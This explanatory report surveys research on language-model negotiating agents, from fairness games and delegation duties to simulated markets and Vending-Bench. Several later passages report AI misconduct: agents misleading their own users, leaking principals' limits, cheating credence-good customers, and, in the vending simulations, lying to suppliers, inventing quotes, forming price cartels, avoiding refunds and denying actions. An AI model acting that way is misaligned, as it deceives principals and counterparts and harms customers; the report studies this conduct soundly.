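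Agents that know what the other side wants don't necessarily bargain better. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what their partners wanted. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better terms, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. An agent may therefore get a poor deal because it fails to use information it has.

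### Training a model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then negotiated with GPT-4.1 and received rewards for using the commands correctly, making consistent offers and getting a larger share of the surplus.

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
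|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's share against o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate with GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

Imitation roughly doubled the models' shares of the surplus in most cases, and the improvement held against o3-mini, which neither model had faced in training. But a larger share doesn't raise profit if too few deals close. Before training, the 14B seller closed 97.3 percent of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and kept 39.4 percent of the surplus in them, or about 38 percent of what was available. After imitation it closed only half of the deals, so even keeping two thirds of the surplus in those would have earned it about 33 percent.

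The reward used in the second stage undid the gains. An agent got nothing for its share whether it walked away from a bad offer or accepted a loss, while almost any profitable deal earned something. The models learned to close deals, and their shares fell back to about where they had started.

Neither stage included any mention of fairness. The researchers didn't run a dictator or ultimatum game at any stage, so nobody knows whether the models' play in those games changed along with their sales. If the 8B model's dictator gift had stayed the same while its share as a buyer went from 22 to 41 percent and back, the gift would have been useless for predicting these changes. Running a dictator game with all three versions of each model would be an inexpensive way to check whether the gifts changed.

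### Three reasons to accept 80

A seller who accepts an equal split may want equality, be eager for a deal or misjudge what the buyer will do. Suppose the bicycle still costs the seller 60, and the seller knows it is worth 100 to the buyer. The buyer offers 80. The seller can accept, or demand 90 and risk losing the sale. The buyer would agree to 90 three times out of four. Any of the three explanations could lead the seller to accept 80.

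- A fair seller, with the same alpha of 0.5 and beta of 0.6 as before, gets a utility of 20 from selling at 80 but only 18 from selling at 90, because it dislikes being ahead. This seller would rather have 80 even if the buyer were certain to pay 90.
- An eager seller cares about money but also values closing a deal at 15. Accepting is worth 20 + 15 = 35. Demanding 90 is worth 0.75 × (30 + 15) = 33.75.
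- A seller who bargains badly cares only about money but thinks the buyer will agree to 90 only half the time. Accepting is worth 20, and demanding 90 seems to be worth 0.5 × 30 = 15.

All three accept 80. A seller who cared only about money and knew the true odds would demand 90, because a 75% chance of gaining 30 is worth 22.5 on average, more than the 20 gained by accepting 80. An observer can't distinguish the three from the price alone but can do so by changing one fact at a time.

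| What changes | Fair seller | Eager seller | Seller who bargains badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller learns that the buyer is certain to accept 90 | Accepts 80 | Demands 90 | Demands 90 |
| The seller learns the true odds of 75 percent | Accepts 80 | Accepts 80 | Demands 90 |
| The bicycle is worth 160 to the buyer, and the seller knows it | Refuses 80 | Accepts 80 | Accepts 80 |

As in the first bicycle example, the fair seller won't take less than 85 when the bicycle is worth 160 to the buyer. The other two sellers ignore the buyer's gain, so they accept as before if they think the odds of getting 90 haven't changed.

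Real models may combine these motives, and an instruction from the owner could produce the same behavior as any of them. The bad bargainer might also have another weakness, such as failing to use the odds after learning them, which would make it look eager in the second test. The last test avoids that problem because only a seller that cares about the buyer's gain has a reason to change its answer. It would also be easy to run in the existing simulations, since researchers already set the buyer's value and would only need to show it to the seller.

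## Delegation experiments: what changes when the agent acts for someone else

A fair-minded seller that prefers 80 to a guaranteed 90 gives up its own money, but when an agent makes that choice, the bicycle's owner loses the money. Generosity looks like a virtue in the games because giving away half of an imaginary $100 costs nobody anything. In a sale, it may mean that the agent isn't doing its job.

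### Generosity with somebody else's money

Human agents have legal duties to the people they act for, called principals. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) takes these duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an American legal reference work. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its authority, keep the principal's confidences, and be candid and diligent.

None of these duties rules out an even split. If the bicycle's owner says she wants a neighbour to get a good price, an agent that sells at 80 is following her wishes. Without that instruction, an agent that knows the buyer would pay 100 but asks for only 80 may be breaching its duty of loyalty. In Liu's version of the duties, even a loyal agent may not make false claims on the principal's behalf, so it can open at 120 but can't invent a rival buyer.

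A gift of half is also harder to interpret when the money belongs to someone else. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* uses a simple formula for the cost of breaking a norm. A player who gives c when the norm is a larger amount c* gets

u = x − γ(c* − c)²,

where x is the money the player keeps and γ is how much the player minds falling short. Take a dictator with £10, a norm of £5 and a γ of 0.25. This dictator gives £3, because beyond that point an extra pound costs more than the discomfort it removes.

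Suppose the money belongs to a principal, and the model counts each of the principal's pounds as worth w to itself. It then gives 5 − 2w pounds. If w is 1, it still gives £3, and if w is 0, it gives £5, because following the norm no longer costs it anything. An agent that splits evenly may therefore care a lot about fairness, or not at all about its principal's money. A game played with the model's own notional money doesn't measure w.

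Even perfectly loyal agents can produce bad results when both sides use them. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat agent design as a game between the people the agents serve, and argue that its equilibria can be collectively harmful. Suppose the bicycle's seller and buyer each choose between a tough agent, which insists on 30 of the 40 surplus, and a soft one, which aims for half but takes 10 if it has to. Two soft agents get 20 each. A tough agent gets 30 against a soft one, which gets 10, and two tough agents never reach a deal. If each side sends a tough agent half the time, tough and soft agents both earn 15 on average, so neither side gains by changing. A quarter of the sales fail, and both sides earn less than they would with two soft agents.

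An owner who switches to a soft agent on her own doesn't solve this problem. She still expects 15, and the buyer's average rises to 25. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediation that changes everyone's incentives and doesn't depend on individual agents being kind.

### What people expect of a model that acts for them

The norm study measured what people consider appropriate when a model makes these decisions for someone. In its first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain judged every way of splitting £10 in a dictator game, from giving nothing to giving everything. About half judged a human dictator, and the rest judged a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. The researchers paid a bonus for picking the most common answer, so that people would report the shared norm and not just their own opinion. Ratings ran from −1 for "very socially inappropriate" to 1 for "very socially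 appropriate".

People rated the equal split highest in both cases, but they rated the model lower than the human for every gift from £0 to £7. The difference was 0.21 for a gift of £4 and 0.20 for a gift of £5.

The researchers conclude that people disapprove of low offers from models. That may be right, since the difference shrank for gifts of more than half. But people marked the model down almost as much for an equal split as for a slightly stingy one, so some may simply dislike leaving such a decision to a machine.

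In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it is to reject various offers in an ultimatum game. Participants found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer when a model made it on someone's behalf than when a person made it. But they found it more appropriate to reject a generous offer from a model, by 0.12 for an offer of 6 out of 10 and 0.17 for an offer of all 10. When the model was the responder, participants found its rejections about as appropriate as a person's.

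The researchers think people disapprove of very generous offers because such offers are unfair to the person the model is acting for. If so, ordinary people recognise something like the legal duty of loyalty. But rejecting an offer of 8 out of 10 doesn't help that person, who then loses the remaining 2. Some participants may have thought the model made such a large offer by mistake.

What people judge appropriate may also differ from what they do. The researchers cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people played repeatedly against an AI. Those players rejected low offers more often, and high offers less often, when the offers came from the AI rather than from humans.

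The main limitation in applying the norm study to trading agents is that none of its participants judged a sale. People who approve of splitting a windfall evenly may not approve of an agent that gives the buyer half the gains from a sale.

### Keeping to the limit and keeping it secret

Liu's benchmark tests whether agents serve their principals. It covers 17 open-weight models in 1,435 simulated negotiations over things like refunds, hospital bills and private sales. Each agent's instructions state the principal's limit and a better value that the agent can accept without asking. The agent must get the principal's approval for any deal between the two. The other side follows a fixed script in which it usually concedes little by little. But if the agent reveals the limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and holds firm.

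An agent counts as a faithful success only if it reaches a deal within its instructions when one is possible, walks away when none is, and doesn't breach loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Liu records candour and diligence separately.

| Agent | Faithful success | Deals reached | Average surplus (0 = limit, 1 = best achievable) | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rule-based program | 92% | 82% | 0.70 | 0% |
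| Same program, with one sentence that reveals the limit | 0% | 60% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (best model) | 75% | 82% | 0.32 | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 0.12 | 18% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | −0.01 | 80% |

Across all 17 models, 48 percent of agreements breached at least one of the three duties, with a range from 18 percent for the best model to 96 percent for the worst. Models that closed more deals also tended to have more faithful successes, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The deal rate is therefore a rough guide for choosing between these models, but the owner still couldn't assume that a particular deal was sound.

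Most of these failures had little to do with giving money away. Loyalty breaches, in which a model accepted a deal worse than its principal's limit, occurred in at most 6 percent of negotiations for 15 of the models. Models revealed the limit much more often. In one case, the best model asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but mentioned that its client would complain about anything less than $145. The provider settled at $145. The dictator and ultimatum games give players no secret to keep, so a game profile can't predict this kind of mistake.

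The benchmark's main score does not measure the kind of generosity that a profile measures. An agent that sells the bicycle for 61 to a buyer who would pay 100 can still count as a complete success if it followed its instructions and did not reveal the limit. The separate surplus measure reflects the loss. The best model closed as many deals as the careful program but got less than half as much surplus (0.32 compared with 0.70). If 100 were the best achievable price for the bicycle, those scores would correspond to prices of about 73 and 88.

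A low surplus may also reflect poor arguing rather than generosity. The scripted opponent also concedes more when an agent produces a relevant receipt or escalates a complaint, so an agent that does neither can end up with less.

Liu also tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-9B, more faithful. A checklist of its duties had no significant effect. Code that blocked unauthorised steps prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't stop the model from revealing secrets. In the transfer experiments, personas that specified what models should value changed their behaviour far more than the checklist did, so it may be easier to give a model a goal than to make it careful.

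These figures probably make the strongest current agents look worse than they are. Liu ran the models with their extended reasoning switched off or set low, and didn't test any of the leading commercial systems. The scripted opponent is also better at exploiting a revealed limit than most language models.

### What the model, the provider and the prompt each change

A principal also decides which model to use and what to tell it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares these choices in 2,160 baseline negotiations, in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played both sides. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low.

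The prompt also gives each side a patience parameter, δ, which both sides can see. A profit agreed in round t is worth

profit × δ^(t − 1).

With a δ of 0.9, a profit of 100 agreed in the third round is worth 81. With a δ of 0.4, it is worth only 16, so an impatient agent has good reason to settle early. The researchers sort the models into three tiers by capability. They ran extra negotiations between different models, and some of the figures below come from them.

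| What changes | Share of the possible surplus achieved, before the cost of delay | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Model tier | 91.0% for the lowest tier, 98.9% for the highest | 35% when GPT-5-mini buys from GPT-5.2, 52% when they swap roles |
| Provider | Above 95% in every pairing of top models from different providers | 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba, with each model playing itself |
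| Stated patience | About 95% whichever side is more patient | 40% when the seller is more patient, 71% when the buyer is |

Better models mainly increase the total, while the provider and the stated patience mainly affect how it is split. In the paper's analysis, patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share, but all the factors together explain only 15.4 percent of the variation, so patience accounts for about 14 percent of the overall variation. The analysis also left out the provider. The averages in the table suggest that provider and patience matter about equally, since each shifts the buyer's share by around 30 percentage points.

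The agents' deals were more equal than game theory predicts. When the seller was patient and the buyer impatient, rational bargaining would have given the buyer about 13 percent of the surplus, but buyers got 40 percent. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, it would have given the buyer about 91 percent, but buyers got 71 percent. Agents that disliked inequality would produce this pattern, but so would agents that cared nothing about fairness and paid too little attention to the discount factor δ.

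Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a problem for the fairness explanation. When it negotiated with itself, the buyer got 91 percent of the surplus. When it sold to the top models from Google and OpenAI, it kept only 27 percent. A model with a general preference for equal shares would not have conceded so much as a seller or taken so much as a buyer.

Some losses came from mistakes rather than preferences. Models in the lowest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, despite instructions not to. The top models never accepted such contracts. Almost all of these contracts involved two older models that don't reason before answering, and the usual cause was an error in estimating revenue.

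A principal can also change the result by stating a δ that differs from the real cost of delay. When the true δ was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers with 0.9 in the prompt, but five of them did better as buyers with a lower number. GPT-5-mini's average payoff as a buyer was 234 higher with 0.7 in the prompt. The stated δ can therefore change how much a model concedes, but it would not change the model's game profile, which is measured without it.

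### A user who stays involved

In most of these experiments, the agent receives its instructions and then acts alone. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared this with keeping the user involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations across eight models and seven games, always with the same model on both sides. In half the runs, one agent could consult a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who also had to approve the final deal.

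The side with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average, on a scale adjusted for each game. Its agent made smaller concessions and held out for longer. The games included an ultimatum game with counteroffers, a simple sale of one good, and the sale of a bicycle. The results therefore allow a small test of whether a model that becomes tougher in the ultimatum game when it has a user also becomes tougher in a sale.

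| Model | Change in payout: ultimatum game | Simple sale | Bicycle sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +23.0% | +43.5% | +20.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +17.0% | +25.6% | −0.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +31.0% | +41.5% | +16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +31.7% | +43.8% | +12.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +20.8% | +24.9% | +8.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | +23.5% | +35.1% | +18.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +28.1% | +38.2% | +13.9% |
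| Qwen3.8 Flash | +32.6% | +33.7% | +8.5% |

The ultimatum game predicts the direction well. Every model gained in both it and the simple sale, and all but Claude Sonnet 5 gained in the bicycle sale. It is less useful for predicting which models gain most. Gains in the ultimatum game correlate at about 0.64 with those in the simple sale and 0.36 with those in the bicycle sale. Neither correlation is statistically significant, which would require about 0.71 with only eight models.

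Even the direction of the effect didn't carry over to every kind of negotiation. In two games where players divide several kinds of goods that they value differently, acting for a user made no significant difference on average. Firmness helps less in those games because the players also have to find trades that benefit both of them.

The user's advice seems to explain the gain. A user who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" produced no improvement, while one who gave guidance only at the start produced about half the gain. The simulated user is a capable model with its own approach to bargaining. When Claude Sonnet 5 played the user instead, the average gain for three models in the ultimatum game fell from 24.9 to 10.8 percent. A real user might give worse advice or tell the agent to be nice.

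Agents could earn a higher payout and still be disloyal in other ways. They misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3 percent of games. One told its user that the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled, from 2.6 to 5.5 percent of games. Even the passive user's agents, which earned no more than agents without a user, misbehaved towards the user in 8.6 percent of games. Pan and colleagues found essentially no correlation between misconduct and payout, so a record of prices wouldn't reveal the misconduct.

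The rates also differed greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards its user in half of its games, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6 percent. Pan and colleagues used another language model to detect misconduct and checked its judgments against one researcher's labels for 20 negotiations, so the exact rates are less certain than the payouts.

### Differences between principals

Real owners differ from one another more than copies of a simulated user do. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for buyer and seller agents and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The results varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people did. When the researchers matched the agents with different counterparts, the results varied with who had written the instructions. The writer mattered as much as shared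 information or code, and often more.

Imas and colleagues found that the gender and personality of the agents' authors helped to predict the results, even though the agents had no information about either. People also differed in what the researchers call "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue what its principal wants. The researchers warn that these differences in fluency could become a new source of economic inequality.

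*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which participants wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the competition involved 286 people and 182,812 negotiations, and the warmth of an agent's language affected the outcome. An agent can be friendly and still ask for a high price, so warm language isn't the same as generosity.

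An agent may therefore sell at a low price because of its owner's instructions rather than the model's attitude to fairness. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where agents traded real belongings, those instructions came from an interview with each owner. Differences between owners, like differences in wording, limit how well even a perfect measure of the model can forecast individual prices.

### Dividing things between other people

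Some agents won't be on either side of a trade. A housing association might ask one to divide a repair budget among tenants, or a charity might ask one to share out donated goods. The dictator game is a poor model of these tasks because it measures how much a player will give up for someone else, and the agent has no share of its own to give up.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't help either, because it compares the tenants only with the agent and not with each other. If the agent gets nothing and two tenants get y and z, its utility in their version for several players is

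U = −(α/2)(y + z).

The agent is never ahead, so beta, which the dictator game is supposed to reveal, has no effect. With £120 to divide, U is −60α for every split, so the formula ranks them all equally. If alpha is above zero, the agent would prefer to leave the whole budget unspent. The theory describes people who have a stake in the outcome, and no value of alpha or beta makes it a rule for dividing things fairly between others.

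The agent has to weigh the tenants' interests against each other. Suppose tenant A gets one unit of benefit from each pound spent and tenant B gets two, because B's flat is in worse condition.

| Rule | Money for A | Money for B | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | £60 | £60 | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Equal benefit | £80 | £40 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Greatest total benefit | £0 | £120 | 0 | 240 | 240 |

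In a standard dictator game, a dollar is worth the same to both players, so splitting the money equally also splits the benefit equally, and every split gives the same total benefit. A model that gives half could therefore be following any of the three rules, and it would still have to choose between them when dividing the repair budget.

Earlier results give conflicting hints about that choice. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, the models' choices in short tests depended on the total and hardly at all on equality. If they treated the tenants the same way, they would give everything to B. But in *Outraged AI*, models that observed other players often punished even a slightly unequal split, which suggests they would divide the money equally. Neither experiment asked a model to divide a budget in which it had no stake.

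A more suitable measurement would have the model divide things between other people and vary how much each of them benefits. For example, suppose the model values a division at

total benefit − λ × (difference between the two benefits),

where λ is the weight it puts on equality. If A gets m pounds, the total benefit is 240 − m. As long as A is the one who benefits less, the difference is 240 − 3m. Each extra pound for A therefore lowers the total by 1 but narrows the difference by 3. If λ is above one third, the model gives A £80 so that both tenants benefit equally. If λ is below one third, it gives B everything.

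Changing how much B benefits from each pound would move this threshold, so a series of these choices could narrow down λ. The researcher would also have to tell the model what the association wants. If the association always repairs the worst flat first, for example, it has already decided how to weigh its tenants' interests, and an agent that split the money evenly would be ignoring its instructions.

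## Simulated markets and shops: conduct with many traders and over long periods

A shop has rivals, returning customers and a year-end bank balance, each of which can reward conduct that the sale of a single bicycle wouldn't. Researchers have built simulated markets and shops with these features. They didn't also give the models a dictator or ultimatum game, so the results can't be used to test any one model's profile, but they do show what kinds of conduct a profile would have to forecast.

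### Sellers who know more than their customers

A driver can't tell whether a faulty car needs a major or a minor repair, and may not know afterwards whether the garage did the work it charged for. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 act as both buyers and sellers in a market for credence goods, using the rules of an experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran with people in 2011.

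Each market has four sellers and four customers. A customer's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller can tell which. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes small problems. The expensive one costs 6 and fixes both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away gets 1.6. Sellers post a price for each treatment and can then cheat in three ways:

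- Undertreatment: the seller gives the cheap treatment for a big problem, so the customer pays and still has the problem.
- Overtreatment: the seller gives the expensive treatment for a small problem.
- Overcharging: the seller gives the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one.

If nothing stops a selfish seller, it always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. A customer who expects this has an even chance of being cured, which is worth 5 on average, so they should pay no more than 3. The seller and customer then gain a total of 3, compared with 6 under honest treatment.

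Erlei and Meub gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the two payoffs combined. In one-off markets, the sellers without an objective planned to cheat every time, like those told to be selfish, and set prices of about 5 and 8. Customers came only to the sellers told to maximise the combined payoff, whose prices of about 2 and 6 left them no profit. Making sellers liable for a cure brought every customer back, although the selfish sellers and those without an objective still overcharged.

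When the same eight agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part. The table compares these markets with the human markets studied by Dulleck and colleagues. Customers couldn't recognise a seller from one round to the next or check which treatment they had received.

| Sellers | Price paid | Undertreatment of big problems | Overcharging | Seller's profit per round | Customer's profit per round |
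|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.35 | 73% | 79% | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 4.66 | 100% | 62% | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 3.95 | 100% | 99% | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 4.37 | 2% | 4% | −0.01 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 3.43 | 6% | 7% | −0.82 | 6.23 |

People cheated often, but GPT-5.1 cheated either nearly always or hardly ever, depending on a sentence in its prompt. Even the prompt without an objective stated that the model had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem and told it to find a strategy for the game, which may have suggested cheating.

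The sellers told to care only about fairness ended up with nothing, while their customers gained 5.55 each. The experimenters knew the agents' preference exactly because they had written it. That preference predicted honesty well but predicted the division of the gains very badly, probably because of competition, as in Fehr and Schmidt's result for sellers bidding for a single buyer.

Fairness could also be wasteful, since the fairness-minded sellers overtreated more than those that were selfish or had no objective. Suppose a seller charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, and a customer has a small problem. The seller gains 1 from either treatment, but the customer gains 7 from the cheap one and only 3 from the expensive one. A seller that dislikes being behind prefers the expensive treatment because it narrows the gap from 6 to 2, although it leaves the customer 4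 worse off and the seller no better off.

The customers' agents were easy to exploit. In one version, sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. Without an objective, they asked for about 4 and 7 in the one-off market, which meant a profit of 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one. A customer could have worked out that such a seller would always choose the cheap treatment, leaving an average gain of 1, less than the 1.6 for staying away. Every customer came anyway. Over 16 rounds, this rule raised the efficiency of the human markets from 0.13 to 0.34 on Erlei and Meub's scale and lowered that of the markets without an objective from 0.47 to 0.09. (The human and model scores aren't directly comparable with each other, because human sellers could also earn 1.6 by staying out.)

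When sellers were told to be selfish, customers did worse if they could identify them, even though repeated dealing should let customers punish a cheat they recognise. Over 16 rounds, the four customers together earned $55 when they could identify sellers and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by not trading at all. When sellers had no objective, being able to identify them helped the customers.

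### Haggling in a crowd

In a double auction, buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their asking prices until a bid and an asking price meet. Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people trading this way, each knowing only their own reservation price, soon settle near the price at which supply equals demand. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated his experiment with language models in place of people.

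There are 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with reservation prices from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade. The pair with the most to gain from trading gains $2.50 between them, the next pair gains $2.00, and so on down to zero for the sixth, so the maximum total gain in a round is $7.50. Each of the five rounds lasts up to 300 turns, which agents take in random order. These are the results for the last round. Price spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

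| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price spread | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini moved towards the competitive price roughly as people do. Struski and colleagues conclude that markets of models are less efficient than human ones. The prices support this conclusion, but the paper gives no efficiency figure for Smith's human traders, so the size of the difference is unknown.

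GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents conceded as little as possible. They improved on each other's offers by $0.01 at a time, and the round often ended before the gap closed. More turns might have produced more trades. Yet when the other side had made the opening offer, the agents' own first offer was their reservation price in all but one case, which meant offering to trade for no gain. A researcher could therefore judge the model generous or stingy depending on whether they looked only at its first offers or only at its later concessions.

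Supply and demand were symmetric, so any difference between buyers and sellers came from the model. With GPT-5.4 mini, over 90 percent of sellers' price improvements were one cent, while nearly 40 percent of buyers' were more than 25 cents. The effect of role on bargaining in two-party sales therefore also appears in markets with many traders.

Struski and colleagues also warn against inferring motives from prices. Other researchers have treated high prices and endless one-cent undercutting as signs of collusion. In this study, both appeared in markets where agents could only post offers. The models may simply fail to reach the competitive price, so a message that proposes a cartel is much better evidence of collusion than either pattern.

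### Taking the first offer

When many businesses could serve a customer, the customer's agent has to find one that meets the customer's requirements. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, examines this in an open-source simulation where agents search for businesses, exchange messages and pay. The simulation had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a plate of flautas somewhere with live music. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the usual price of the items to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. If the meal usually costs $12, paying $10 for it at a restaurant with live music leaves the customer $14 better off, while paying $10 at one without music leaves the customer $10 worse off.

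When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did worse but still beat a program that simply picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

Customers' total gains fell as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. The drop was 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see.

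The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never choosing the third. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme, but with contractors it still chose the first proposal in 60 percent of cases and the third in 13.3 percent. This does no harm if later proposals are no better, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that it contributes to the losses from long lists, where the first reply is more likely to come from an unsuitable business.

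Suppose a buyer's agent pays 90 for a bicycle because it accepts the first seller to reply, when another seller would have taken 70. The buyer has lost 20, and the sales record would look the same if the agent had wanted the seller to do well. Forecasting that price would require knowing how fast the sellers reply, and the agent's alpha and beta would not help. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

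### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and keeping the machine filled. It was designed to test whether a model can stay coherent through a long task, rather than how it treats others. Backlund and Petersson's employer, the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, has since added harder conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the later version as a full simulated year with disruptions and suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, scored as an average over five runs. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, each model starts with $500 and only the final bank balance counts. The prompt tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance.

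In the multi-agent Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. They know their rivals are AIs but not which models they are, because each uses a human pseudonym.

The reports became notorious in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the unofficial site Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' findings, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among the year's successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. It got a 40 percent price cut from a supplier after falsely claiming to buy more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It also cited rival quotes that appeared nowhere in the simulation. Inc. reprints a message in which the model proposed to competitors in the Arena that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism adds that the model sent rivals to expensive suppliers, later denied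 doing so, and sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to competitors who had run short.

Later models didn't follow a steady trend. In April, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Its source was a post by Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, but the post cited Andon Labs' results. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the next Claude model made less money and still joined price cartels, but less often. It found no case of the deception seen in the model's predecessors.

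The milder conduct didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, describes a model that told a supplier about a nonexistent cheaper quote from a competitor, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only this model initiated price collusion. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

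In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 met in the Arena. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 remarked that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Over six Arena runs, it paid customers $8.54.

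Opus 5 also holds the record in the single-player version, with an average balance of about $11,182. That version has no rivals to betray, although some reports attribute the record to the model's broken deals. In the Arena round on 24 July, Opus 5 came second, with about $7,000 to Sol's $7,400.

These reports are good evidence that the models can behave this way, but weaker evidence of how often they do. Many of the details come from single episodes that Andon Labs picked out of very long logs. The count of broken truces doesn't measure how likely a model is to break an agreement, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break.

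### Profit, rivals and time

Suppose three machines sell a total of 300 bottles a day, each bottle costs the seller $1.50, and customers buy from the cheapest machine or split evenly when prices are equal. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and earns a profit of $65 a day. If one drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 and earns $192. If the others cut their prices to cost the next day, no machine earns a profit after that.

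Keeping the agreement yields $130 over two days and $195 over three, compared with $192 from undercutting. So keeping it is more profitable only if the shop has at least three days left. A long horizon makes it profitable to keep a promise to other sellers, but here the promise is to collude against customers. Sol told its rivals that they would all sell out in a couple of days, which in the example is just short enough for undercutting to pay.

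Refunds should also be worthwhile when the shop has time left to trade. If a refund of $2.50 brings back a customer who buys three more drinks at a profit of $1 each, the shop gains $0.50. The same refund is a pure loss on the last day of the year, or on any day if refunds don't affect how the simulated customers shop. TechRepublic makes the similar point that agents with a hard target may learn that complaints don't change the outcome.

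A contest changes an agent's incentives more than a profit target does. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that threatens the less profitable agents with shutdown. An agent that wants money is content for all three machines to earn $65. An agent that has to finish ahead gains nothing from that tie, but it gains from a rival's loss even if it earns no more itself. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this preference for being ahead is a negative beta, which they assume nobody has. The prompt creates the same incentive whatever the model's own beta is.

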